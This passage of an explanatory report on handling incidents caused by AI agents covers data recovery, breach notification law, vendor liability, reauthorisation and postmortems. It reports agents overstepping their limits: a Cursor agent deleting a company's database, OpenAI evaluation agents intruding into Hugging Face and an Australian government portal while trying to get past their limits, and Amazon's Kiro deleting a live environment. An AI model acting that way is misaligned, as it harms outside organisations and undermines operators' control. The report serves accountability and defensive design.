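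Railway recovered the deleted data on the Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he and Crane connected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up its own, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He does not specify which copy Railway used, but the recovery clearly depended on copies that only Railway could reach.

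The companies involved took very different views of what they owed:

- **PocketOS.** Crane accepted the work of getting his customers running again. He blamed Cursor and Railway for the deletion, and said he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. He had also contacted lawyers.
- **Cursor and Anthropic.** Leib had asked both for comment. Tom's Hardware, writing the same week, had seen no statement from either about its part in the deletion.
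- **Railway.** Cooper called the cause a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Railway still recovered the data and changed its software so that deletions sent by other programs, like those made on its website, take effect only after 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the choice of token clearer.

None of these accounts mentions an offer to compensate the rental businesses, which lost a Saturday's work.

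Crane and Railway also disagreed about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available, though he conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. This disagreement might matter a great deal in court, but Railway was right to restore the data without waiting for it to be resolved.

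The 30-minute recovery suggests that most of the delay came from reaching someone who could help. Crane says he alerted Cooper in a public post on X within ten minutes, but that gave him no right to a response by any particular time. He wants hosting companies to publish how quickly they will recover data. Before a company lets an agent near its production systems, it should at least ask its host whom to call at the weekend, how long a recovery takes and whether deleting a volume also deletes its backups.

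### When the harm falls on outsiders

PocketOS could ask for help because it knew its data had gone, but an outside organisation may not know that an agent has touched its systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that stay within one organisation from those that work in a shared environment or on the open internet. Once an agent leaves its own organisation, the company running it can still stop it but can no longer reach everything it affects. If the agent damages another organisation's servers, only that organisation can rebuild them.

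The company therefore owes an outside victim prompt notice and a full account of what the agent accessed, because the company holds logs the victim has never seen. It should also destroy any data the agent copied and offer to pay for the repair. Two OpenAI cases from 2026 show how much difference prompt notice makes.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 10–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
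| OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI gave notice | 21 July, publicly | 10 September, by email |
| Time from knowledge to notice | One day | At least 29 days |
| Had the victim noticed? | Yes | No |

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which compares incidents at several AI companies, gives the Hugging Face dates. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI connected its own agents to it. That makes the one-day figure less impressive, because Hugging Face was already investigating and the news was public. But Hugging Face still learned from the notice who was responsible and who held the missing evidence. OpenAI's report in August also listed the damage, which included code run on 41 production machines and four private code repositories downloaded. Hugging Face could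 compare such a list with its own findings to check that its repairs had missed nothing.

The Medicare portal, run by the government agency Services Australia, holds statistics about the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

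OpenAI caused the longest delay after discovery, and the Australian government added a shorter one. OpenAI could have prevented some of the government's delay by telephoning. The email was still useful because it described what the agent had read, reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also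 agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

Four weeks was too long to spend checking the facts before warning Services Australia. A short warning would have let the agency search its own logs and close the weakness while OpenAI kept investigating. Other people could have used the same weakness during the delay. A day or two of checking can be justified, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and may frighten the public.

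OpenAI says it has changed how it notifies victims. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company will now notify them even when it doesn't fully understand what happened, and that it told the New South Wales government about a later intrusion within 48 hours. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing past runs. However, Services Australia's own staff had to investigate the weakness and strengthen the portal. A company that accepts a duty to repair should offer to pay for that work as well as apologise.

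Raftari reports that Google told three organisations that its Gemini model had entered their systems, but at first made no public announcement because it judged they had suffered no damage. Private notice may be enough if everyone affected receives it and nobody else is exposed to the same fault. Anthropic's first company-wide review missed a January incident, which was discovered only after staff examined sessions the review had left out. A company that tells its partners it has found nothing should therefore also tell them what it searched.

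### Reporting deadlines

In many cases, the reporting rules in the table below would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone, because most of them apply to the organisation whose service or data was harmed, not to the company whose agent caused the harm. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a requirement.

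| Rule | Who must report | What triggers it | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Larger organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health, cloud services and online marketplaces | An incident with a significant effect on their services | Early warning 24 hours after becoming aware; fuller notice within 72 hours; final report a month after that notice |
| DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance | Banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies | A major technology incident | First notice 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; update 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after the update |
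| SEC cyber disclosure rule | Companies listed in the United States | A cybersecurity incident that investors would consider important ("material") | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Normally 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches |

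Reporting duties under NIS2 and DORA can apply even when there is no attacker. An agent that takes down a hospital's booking system by mistake can trigger NIS2, and one that deletes a bank's payment records can trigger DORA. The SEC's rule covers "unauthorized" occurrences, but the SEC said when it adopted the rule in 2023 that an accident can count. If an agent loses or exposes personal data in the EU, the company may also have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, which the European Commission has proposed extending to 96. Several of these regimes don't cover an ordinary online shop, but data protection law usually still applies to it.

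It is hard to say when the AI Act's rule, Article 73, starts to apply. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus left it unchanged except for provisions with their own dates (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so formally it already applies. However, it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

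In practice, incident reporting will therefore probably start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, supported this reading by including incident reporting among the high-risk duties that lawmakers had agreed to delay. Providers can prepare in the meantime with the draft guidance and reporting template, on which the Commission consulted in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Some reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus gives the office sole supervision of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

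A company that only uses a high-risk system has a shorter deadline than the system's provider. If the company identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

### When the clock starts if nobody saw the agent act

Each of these notification periods starts when the organisation learns or decides something, not when the agent acts. Under NIS2 and the AI Act, the period starts when the organisation becomes aware. Under DORA, periods run from awareness and from classification. The SEC's four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, but it must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, so it can't gain time by putting off the decision.

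Suppose an agent deletes payment records at a European bank at 3 a.m. on Sunday, and an engineer notices they are missing at 9 a.m. on Monday. The bank classifies the incident as major at 11 a.m., so the first DORA notice is due at 3 p.m. that day. If the bank's American parent decides on Wednesday that the incident is material, the parent has until the following Tuesday to tell investors.

It is less clear when the notification period starts if the agent recorded its own failure at 3:05 on Sunday, because none of the four rules specifies whether an entry in an agent's log makes the company aware. European data protection regulators treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, which suggests that a person must have reached that conclusion. But a regulator would probably have little sympathy for a company that let an agent close its own alerts or sent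 warnings to an inbox nobody read. The safe policy is to record both when the agent logged the failure and when a person learned of it, and to count from the earlier time if the log contained enough for a person to recognise the incident. Software should also page someone whenever an agent's check after an action fails, so that the two times are only minutes apart.

The legal officer also needs a rule for weak evidence. A first notice can be incomplete, which is why several of these regimes divide reporting into stages. She can state when the agent acted, what it may have reached and what the company doesn't know yet, rather than repeat OpenAI's mistake in August of waiting for a complete account.

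### What the vendor and the insurer will pay

After compensating its customers, a company will want to recover the money from the agent's supplier. Standard contracts often make this difficult, even if the supplier was clearly at fault.

A liability cap limits the total the vendor owes, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Many contracts also exclude certain losses, usually lost profits. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims from outsiders. In AI contracts it commonly covers copyright claims over a model's output, and a bad restart would not lead to such a claim. A service credit refunds part of the monthly fee when the vendor's service is unavailable. It may not apply if the agent was running normally but did the wrong thing. In the PocketOS case, for example, Railway's platform accepted a valid token and carried out the request.

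In this invented example, a faulty update from the vendor of OPS-014 causes the agent to remove healthy servers across the retailer's web services. The vendor admits the fault. The outage lasts four hours and costs the retailer £900,000. The retailer pays £60,000 a year for the agent, and the vendor's liability is capped at the same amount. The retailer's cyber insurance covers lost profit only after an outage has lasted eight hours, and the retailer pays the first £50,000 of any claim.

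| Loss | Amount | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Retailer is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on lost sales | £520,000 | Nothing, because the contract excludes it | Nothing, because the outage was too short | £520,000 |
| Compensation to customers | £210,000 | £60,000, the full cap | Nothing, because the policy does not cover it | £150,000 |
| Emergency engineers, notices and call centre | £170,000 | Nothing, because the cap is used up | £120,000 | £50,000 |
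| Total | £900,000 | £60,000 | £120,000 | £720,000 |

The retailer bears 80% of a loss that the vendor caused. A service credit of 10% of one month's fee would add at most £500 to what the retailer recovers, and such credits often count towards the liability cap.

Negotiating a higher cap would shift only part of the loss to the vendor. If the cap were £500,000, the vendor would pay the £380,000 in the last two rows, assuming it accepted payments to customers as a direct loss. The retailer would still bear £520,000, because the contract excludes lost profit regardless of the cap. A buyer who negotiates only the cap may therefore recover less than it expects. Even if the buyer also negotiates the exclusion, a vendor is unlikely to accept a £900,000 risk for £60,000 a year without charging more, so some of the loss will usually stay with the retailer.

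Insurance may also cover less of the loss. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An agent built on a language model could easily fall within them. A similar exclusion in the retailer's cyber policy would raise the retailer's share of the loss to £840,000. Even without an exclusion, a policy written for hacking may not cover damage by an agent that had permission to do what it did. The retailer should describe OPS-014 to its insurer in writing and ask whether the policy covers a mistaken action taken with valid credentials.

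Some of the most useful contract terms do not involve money. A vendor can promise to answer an emergency call within 30 minutes, keep recoverable copies for a fixed period, hand over its logs within a day and warn customers when the same fault has harmed someone else. A guaranteed recovery on Friday afternoon would have helped PocketOS far more than a refund of one month's fees.

The cap does not bind the retailer's customers, who never agreed to it. The retailer still owes them full repair and should keep enough money or credit available to pay its share of a plausible worst case. If it can't afford that share, the agent's permissions are too wide for the contract the retailer has signed.

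### Who switches the agent back on

During the basket incident, the commander and either Tilley or Dudek could agree to restart OPS-014. That check is too weak once the agent has harmed customers, because Tilley wants her agent back and the commander has moved on to other work.

Tilley should make the request, but the owner of every system that failed should have to approve it, in this case the owners of the basket service and the database. The security team should also have to approve the request if the agent went beyond its permissions or someone may have tampered with it. An executive's approval makes sense if the loss exceeded Tilley's repair budget, because the company is deciding whether to risk a similar loss again. Someone outside Tilley's team should run the test and show the results to everyone whose approval is needed.

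OpenAI's evaluations show the danger of restarting too soon. Raftari recounts that agents misused one of the company's internal systems in late June, eventually causing an outage. Responders removed the compromised system and revoked its credentials. But the evaluations resumed before the company had connected the separate warnings, and agents reached Hugging Face on 10 July. The responders had repaired the damaged part without finding out why the agents kept trying to get past their limits. Raftari includes "evidence-based reauthorization" among the controls such evaluations need.

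For OPS-014, the tester should first reproduce the failure. With the old action contract and only 80 spare database connections, the agent should add eight servers and exhaust the connections, as it did at 14:11. If it doesn't, the test may not resemble the incident. The tester then repeats the case with the new contract, and the program that checks commands must block the request.

She should also try cases that the new rule might miss:

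- The database does not report how many connections are free, or the figure is ten minutes old. The program should refuse.
- Two services each ask for 200 connections when only 250 are free. The program should allow one request at most.
- There are plenty of spare connections and the service is overloaded. The program should let the agent act, or the fix has made it useless.
- Someone orders a stop while new servers are starting. The agent should stop, and no more servers should appear.

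The agent can regain its permissions one action at a time. Restarting the stalled server at 14:02 worked, so the agent could resume restarts that evening once the service owner agrees. Its permission to add servers should return at L3 and stay there until it has handled perhaps 20 real requests correctly. Twenty requests are too few to prove that the action is safe, but they can expose a mistake in the new rule that the test environment did not.

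Sometimes nobody can explain what the agent did, so there is no fix to test. The approvers then have to assume the agent will do it again and ask how much damage that could cause within the agent's limits. They might let it restart one web server at a time but refuse anything that touches customers' data. If they can't agree, the agent should stay at L2 and engineers should make the changes by hand.

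## Reviewing the incident and assigning responsibility

A few days after the basket incident, the people involved meet to work out why it happened. Engineers call this a review or postmortem, and it ends in a written report. Almost everyone there knows something that makes them look bad. The commander let OPS-014 continue without a supervisor, Tilley signed a contract that ignored database connections, and the database owner let finance run heavy reports in the afternoon. If one of them keeps quiet, the report will probably miss a cause.

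### The blameless review

A blameless review is meant to encourage people to talk by assuring them that they won't be punished for honest mistakes. Its report attributes a failure to the conditions people worked in, not to their character. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* traces the practice to healthcare and aviation, where a hidden mistake can kill someone later. The book advises reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.

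Under this assumption, a reviewer asks the commander what she knew at 14:09 rather than why she failed to freeze the agent, which would lead her to either apologise or defend herself. She can answer that the restart had just worked and that nobody had mentioned connections. The company can act on that answer, for example by showing every commander a list of what an agent may still change.

Even in aviation, protection for people who report their own mistakes has limits. American pilots can report theirs to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

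### Error, risk-taking and recklessness

A "just culture" makes a similar distinction inside a company. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, popularised a version in healthcare that sorts conduct into the three kinds below. The examples are invented.

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error: she did something she did not intend, or misjudged the situation | An engineer removes the wrong server from a list of similar names | Support her and change the list |
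| Risk-taking: she took a shortcut without seeing the danger, or thought it was justified | An approver stops opening the evidence after 200 requests turn out to be fine | Coach her and find out why the shortcut was attractive |
| Recklessness: she knew the danger was serious and unjustified, and ignored it | An engineer disables the program that checks an agent's commands, knowing that nothing else protects the payments database | Discipline her |

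The response to the person involved depends on what they chose to do, not on how much damage followed. An approver who doesn't check the evidence takes the same risk whether the request turns out to be harmless or disastrous. Companies find this hard to apply because they don't hold a review when a skipped check causes no harm.

The substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason helped popularise, is a useful way to check whether someone with similar training would have done the same thing in the same position. In the wrong-cluster case, the retailer could show the one-line request to five other administrators. If four of them approve it, disciplining the approver would do little to prevent another bad restart.

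The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where they draw it. The executive who required only one approval has an interest in calling the approver's twenty-second review reckless, so someone outside that executive's part of the company should classify the conduct.

### When a blameless report protects managers

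The main objection to blameless reviews is that they can hide the decisions of the people with the most power. A report might accurately list "broad permissions and limited night staffing" as contributing factors without identifying who granted the permissions or cut the staffing.

The evidence makes this worse because logs record an engineer's commands with times and a name, while a staffing decision may leave only a line in last year's budget. A reviewer who starts from the logs can easily write far more about the engineer than about the executive who made the staffing decision.

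It is better for a review to name the person behind every decision that mattered, including executives, than to leave out all names, which sounds fair but gives nobody a duty to explain or fix anything. Each person named has to explain the decision and fix what she controls, but the review should not punish her. If the reviewers suspect recklessness, they should refer the case to a separate disciplinary process. Different people should run that process, using the logs and not what she volunteered in the review.

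Some people will still say less once they know their names will appear. The widely circulated version can use job titles instead, which give some anonymity to one of thirty engineers but almost none to a chief technology officer. The company also can't promise complete confidentiality, because a court may order it to hand over the report. The legal officer should explain this before anyone speaks.

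### What changes when an agent acted

Promises won't make an agent more candid. Reviewers may still want to ask it why it acted, and Crane published what he called a written confession from the agent that deleted PocketOS's data. But a language model asked to explain itself writes a plausible account after the event, which may have little to do with what produced the command. A reviewer can treat the account as a hypothesis and test it.

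The reviewer takes the agent's inputs from the decision record and runs the same model on them again, with its tools disconnected so that it can't change anything. One run proves little, but fifty can show how often the fault recurs, and changing one input at a time can show which inputs the fault depends on.

Suppose OPS-014 adds servers in 46 of 50 runs with the data it had at 14:11, but in only three of 50 when the reviewer includes the number of free database connections. The missing figure was then a large part of the cause. But three runs in 50 still go wrong, so Tilley can't rely on better data alone and needs a program that blocks the command. If the agent had added servers in only one of the original 50 runs, the missing figure would be a poor explanation, and tighter limits would matter more than extra data. As with a clean shadow run, 50 runs without the fault would not rule it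 out, because its true rate could still be as high as 6%.

The reviewer also traces the permission that allowed the agent's action. She starts with the credential the agent used, finds the role attached to it, and looks for the change that gave the role that permission. Then she asks who approved the change and what that person knew. For OPS-014, the permission traces back to the contract for adding servers, which Tilley and the service owner signed without asking the database owner.

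Sometimes a review traces an incident to a default setting that nobody remembers choosing. Whoever put the agent into production with that default should then be held responsible. The engineer who launched the agent should be held responsible only if she could have narrowed its permissions.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of AWS went down while engineers were using Kiro, an Amazon coding agent. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, the engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

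In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. The rebuttal describes the interruption as brief but does not give its length or address the reported deletion.

| Question | Amazon's account | The Financial Times's sources |
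|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | The engineer had broader permissions than expected | Engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervening |
| Did it matter that an agent was involved? | No, it was a "coincidence" | Yes, the outages were "entirely foreseeable" |
| Who had to approve the change? | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | No second person, although the company would normally require one |
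| Was there another incident? | Not in AWS | Yes, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer |
| What remedy follows? | Correct the role and look for others like it | Give agents narrower permissions than their operators, and require a second person's approval |

An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that another disputed incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon. This narrows the disagreement slightly, because Amazon disputes where the incident occurred more than whether it did.

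The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than they sound, because in both, the engineer's access let the agent do too much. The term "user error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. The engineer who launched Kiro may not have known how much her role allowed. If so, the person who configured the role has more to explain.

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but an agent actually made it. That is fair, but it doesn't show that an agent was more likely to make the error. Amazon could test this by giving several engineers the same task and access role on a copy of the environment, and running Kiro 50 times under the same conditions. If Kiro deleted the environment in ten runs and none of the engineers did, correcting one role would not be enough,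 because the agent would probably misuse other broad roles. If neither Kiro nor the engineers deleted it, Amazon's account would look much stronger.

The company also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To establish whether they were, it would need to count changes as well as mistakes, and compare similar kinds of work.

After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access and, according to The Decoder, staff training. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with a simple user error. Peer review addresses the gap that the Financial Times's sources described, but the measures don't prove those sources right, since a second reviewer can catch human mistakes too. If reviewers check only who gets access, an agent working for an engineer who already has it could still delete the environment.

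### The outdated wiki

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon said that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Neither Amazon nor Roytburg identifies this incident as the six-hour outage.

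The wrong-cluster case had a similar cause, but there the agent carried out the restart itself, whereas at Amazon a person acted on an agent's advice. Amazon concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact.

The first half of that conclusion is hard to accept because the tool restated an old wiki page as advice, and an engineer reading the page itself might have noticed that it was out of date. A reviewer would need to see the advice exactly as the engineer saw it, including any link to the wiki. If there was no link, the tool's designers would need to explain why.

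The second half is more convincing, because one bad change should not spread so far, whoever suggested it. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, similarly attributes the incident to a lack of safeguards around one person acting on bad information. Updating the wiki would remove this piece of bad advice, but limiting how far a change can spread would also help when other advice is wrong.

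Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal Amazon documents naming "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon says the incidents were unrelated. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an awkward finding. A company can avoid this doubt by keeping every draft of a review and recording who removed a suspected cause and on what evidence.

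Accounts of the remedy conflict too. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wanted more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, in which engineers must document changes and get two reviews. Amazon's denial and the NDTV report could both be accurate if the reviews apply to every change, with or without AI.

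The remedy depends on which diagnosis is right. If AI-assisted changes caused a run of outages, extra sign-off for those changes makes sense. If an outdated page misled one engineer, a senior colleague who trusts the same page might approve the same mistake. In that case, it would be better to give each important page an owner and have the tool show when someone last checked the page. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, but that guidance will also go out of date unless someone is assigned to maintain it.

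### Whom people tend to blame

Amazon described both incidents as user errors. Several experiments suggest that people without a stake in the company may also tend to blame the human, at least when they can't tell what happened.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The first member was always human, and the second was either a human colleague or an AI system. The story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more for the first member.

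In all four studies, participants assigned a human more responsibility when the human was paired with an AI than with a colleague. When 302 people imagined themselves in the team, they assigned themselves an average of 48 points of responsibility with an AI and 41 with a colleague, a fairly small effect (0.24 standard deviations). In the later studies, the gaps were 9 to 14 points (0.40 to 0.71 standard deviations). In a study of 602 people judging someone else, the gap was about the same for falsified financial information as for a less serious filing error that another team had to work overtime to correct.

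Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose. In the same study of 602 people, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. But participants rated autonomy just after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted the second answer to justify the first.

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that people blamed a human more if he could in theory have taken control, even when he lacked the time or ability to do it. In one of the experiments, described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that crashed, and half learned that it had a manual mode. That half condemned the owner more and assigned the manufacturer a smaller share of the liability, though both groups considered the manufacturer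 more liable than the owner. Stories about robotic surgery, X-rays and investments produced similar results.

An Approve button could easily also make its holder look more in control than she was, turning her into a moral crumple zone. Naming a supervisor may have the same effect. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants assigned more responsibility to the supervisor when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, and less to the other parties connected with it.

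Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the AI more of the blame when a human set an innocuous goal and the AI chose illegal means to reach it. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants judged responsibility for a legal decision, and their rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale as the AI's involvement rose from low to high. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found that blame depended on who had broken a norm and that participants treated human and machine offenders similarly.

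These results conflict less than they seem to, because the scenarios differ in who appears to have had control. In the loan studies, nobody could tell who had it. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had people identify mushrooms with the help of an AI app and then read about a poisoning caused by its mistake. How much participants blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to. So people judging the Kiro case might blame the engineer if they heard that she had an approval button, and the agent if they heard that it chose the deletion on its own.

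None of the experiments shows what happens in a real review. The participants read short invented stories and had no logs, colleagues or careers at stake. Nyilasy and colleagues let participants assign responsibility only to the human and the AI, not to the manager who had paired them or the company that had built the AI. Because the story gave no sign of who was at fault, the extra points participants gave the human aren't necessarily a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, though they have published their data.

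As a simple precaution, one member of the review team can read a draft timeline before the meeting that calls the agent "a contractor" and replaces any mention of an override with the number of seconds someone had to use it. If her view of the engineer changes a great deal, the team should ask which facts justify the difference.

### Apportioning responsibility by decision

The review should assign responsibility for specific decisions instead of dividing responsibility for the outcome into percentages. Five kinds of decision matter in most incidents involving an agent: granting permission, setting policy, approving an action, supervising the agent and maintaining the information it uses. The agent owner can gather the evidence, but someone from outside her team should chair the review because she made some of these decisions.

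1. Start from the harm and work backwards, listing each decision that caused it, made it worse or failed to prevent it.
2. Name the person who made each decision. If nobody made one that was needed, name the person whose job it was.
3. Record what she knew, what else she could have done and how much time she had.
4. Ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented or reduced the harm.
5. Let her explain the decision and correct the record. Then judge whether it was sound, an error, a risk or reckless.
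6. Give each corrective action to someone who now has the power to carry it out, even if someone else made the original decision.

The third step protects people who had a duty on paper but no practical way to fulfil it, like the approver in the wrong-cluster case. The fourth step keeps the list short. The chief executive's decision to start an AI programme may have contributed to every incident, but it belongs on the list only if a different decision would probably have prevented the incident under review.

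Outsiders can apply only part of the procedure to the Kiro outage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely.

| Decision | What the public accounts say | Who should explain it, and what |
|---|---|---|
| Granting permission | The role was broader than expected | Whoever configured or approved the role: why it could delete a live environment |
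| Setting policy | The agent reportedly had its operator's permissions, and no second approval was necessary | The head of production access: why the usual approval did not apply. The executives behind the 80% goal: whether it covered risky work |
| Approving | Kiro asks first by default, but the accounts don't say whether it asked about the deletion | The engineer: what she saw and agreed to. If Kiro never asked, whoever changed the default |
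| Supervising | Engineers reportedly let the agent work without intervening | The engineer: whether she could have stopped it. Her manager: whether unattended use was normal |
| Maintaining information | Nothing | The Cost Explorer service owner: whether anything told the agent that the environment was live |

On this evidence, the people who granted the role and set the access policy have the most to explain. They had time to think, and a different decision would have blocked the deletion regardless of why Kiro attempted it. The engineer's share of the responsibility depends on facts Amazon has not published. If she read a clear warning and approved the deletion, she took a serious risk. If a setting let Kiro act without her approval and she didn't know about it, she made at most an ordinary error.

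The argument over "user error" also doesn't address how long the outage lasted. Deleting an environment can take seconds, but customers reportedly went without the service for 13 hours. The service owner should explain why recovery took so long, because the next deletion may not involve an agent.

### Giving each action an owner and a date

The corrective actions below are suggestions for the Kiro case and do not describe what Amazon did. The dates are based on an assumed review date of Monday 5 January 2026.

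| Corrective action | Owner | Due | Evidence that it is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the power to delete live environments from this role, and search for other roles with the same power | Manager of access controls | 9 January | A test deletion fails |
| Require a second person to approve any deletion in production, whoever or whatever proposes it | Head of production access | 16 January | The platform refuses an unapproved test command |
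| Give Kiro its own identity, with fewer permissions than its operator | Kiro's agent owner | 30 January | Logs show the agent and the engineer separately |
| Run the original task 50 times on a copy and report how often Kiro deletes it | An engineer outside the Kiro team | 30 January | The review team has the results and the inputs |
| Rebuild Cost Explorer's environment from scratch, against a target of two hours | Cost Explorer service owner | 27 February | A timed rehearsal |
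| Decide whether the 80% goal should exclude changes to production | The executive who set the goal | 27 February | A written decision with reasons |

The most urgent actions protect customers even if the review's finding about the cause is wrong. The replay can wait a few weeks because a role that can't delete the environment is safe whatever the replay shows. Training isn't in the table because, although it may help engineers choose better tasks for an agent, a trained engineer with a role that has excessive permissions can still cause the same outage at the end of a long shift.

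Each follow-up action needs one named owner, even if a whole team does the work, and should describe a change that someone else can check. "Be more careful with AI tools" can't be checked or marked as finished. The owner should not close her own action. If the change is meant to block deletions, for example, a member of the review team should watch a test deletion fail before the action is closed.

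Reviews often produce sensible actions that teams set aside a month later to work on new features. A company can guard against this by restricting the agent's authority when an action is overdue. If Kiro still had no separate identity on 30 January, it would lose permission to change production until it got one, and engineers would make those changes themselves. An executive could extend the deadline, but only in writing, with a reason and a new date. If another environment were deleted in the meantime, that executive would have to explain the extension at the next review.
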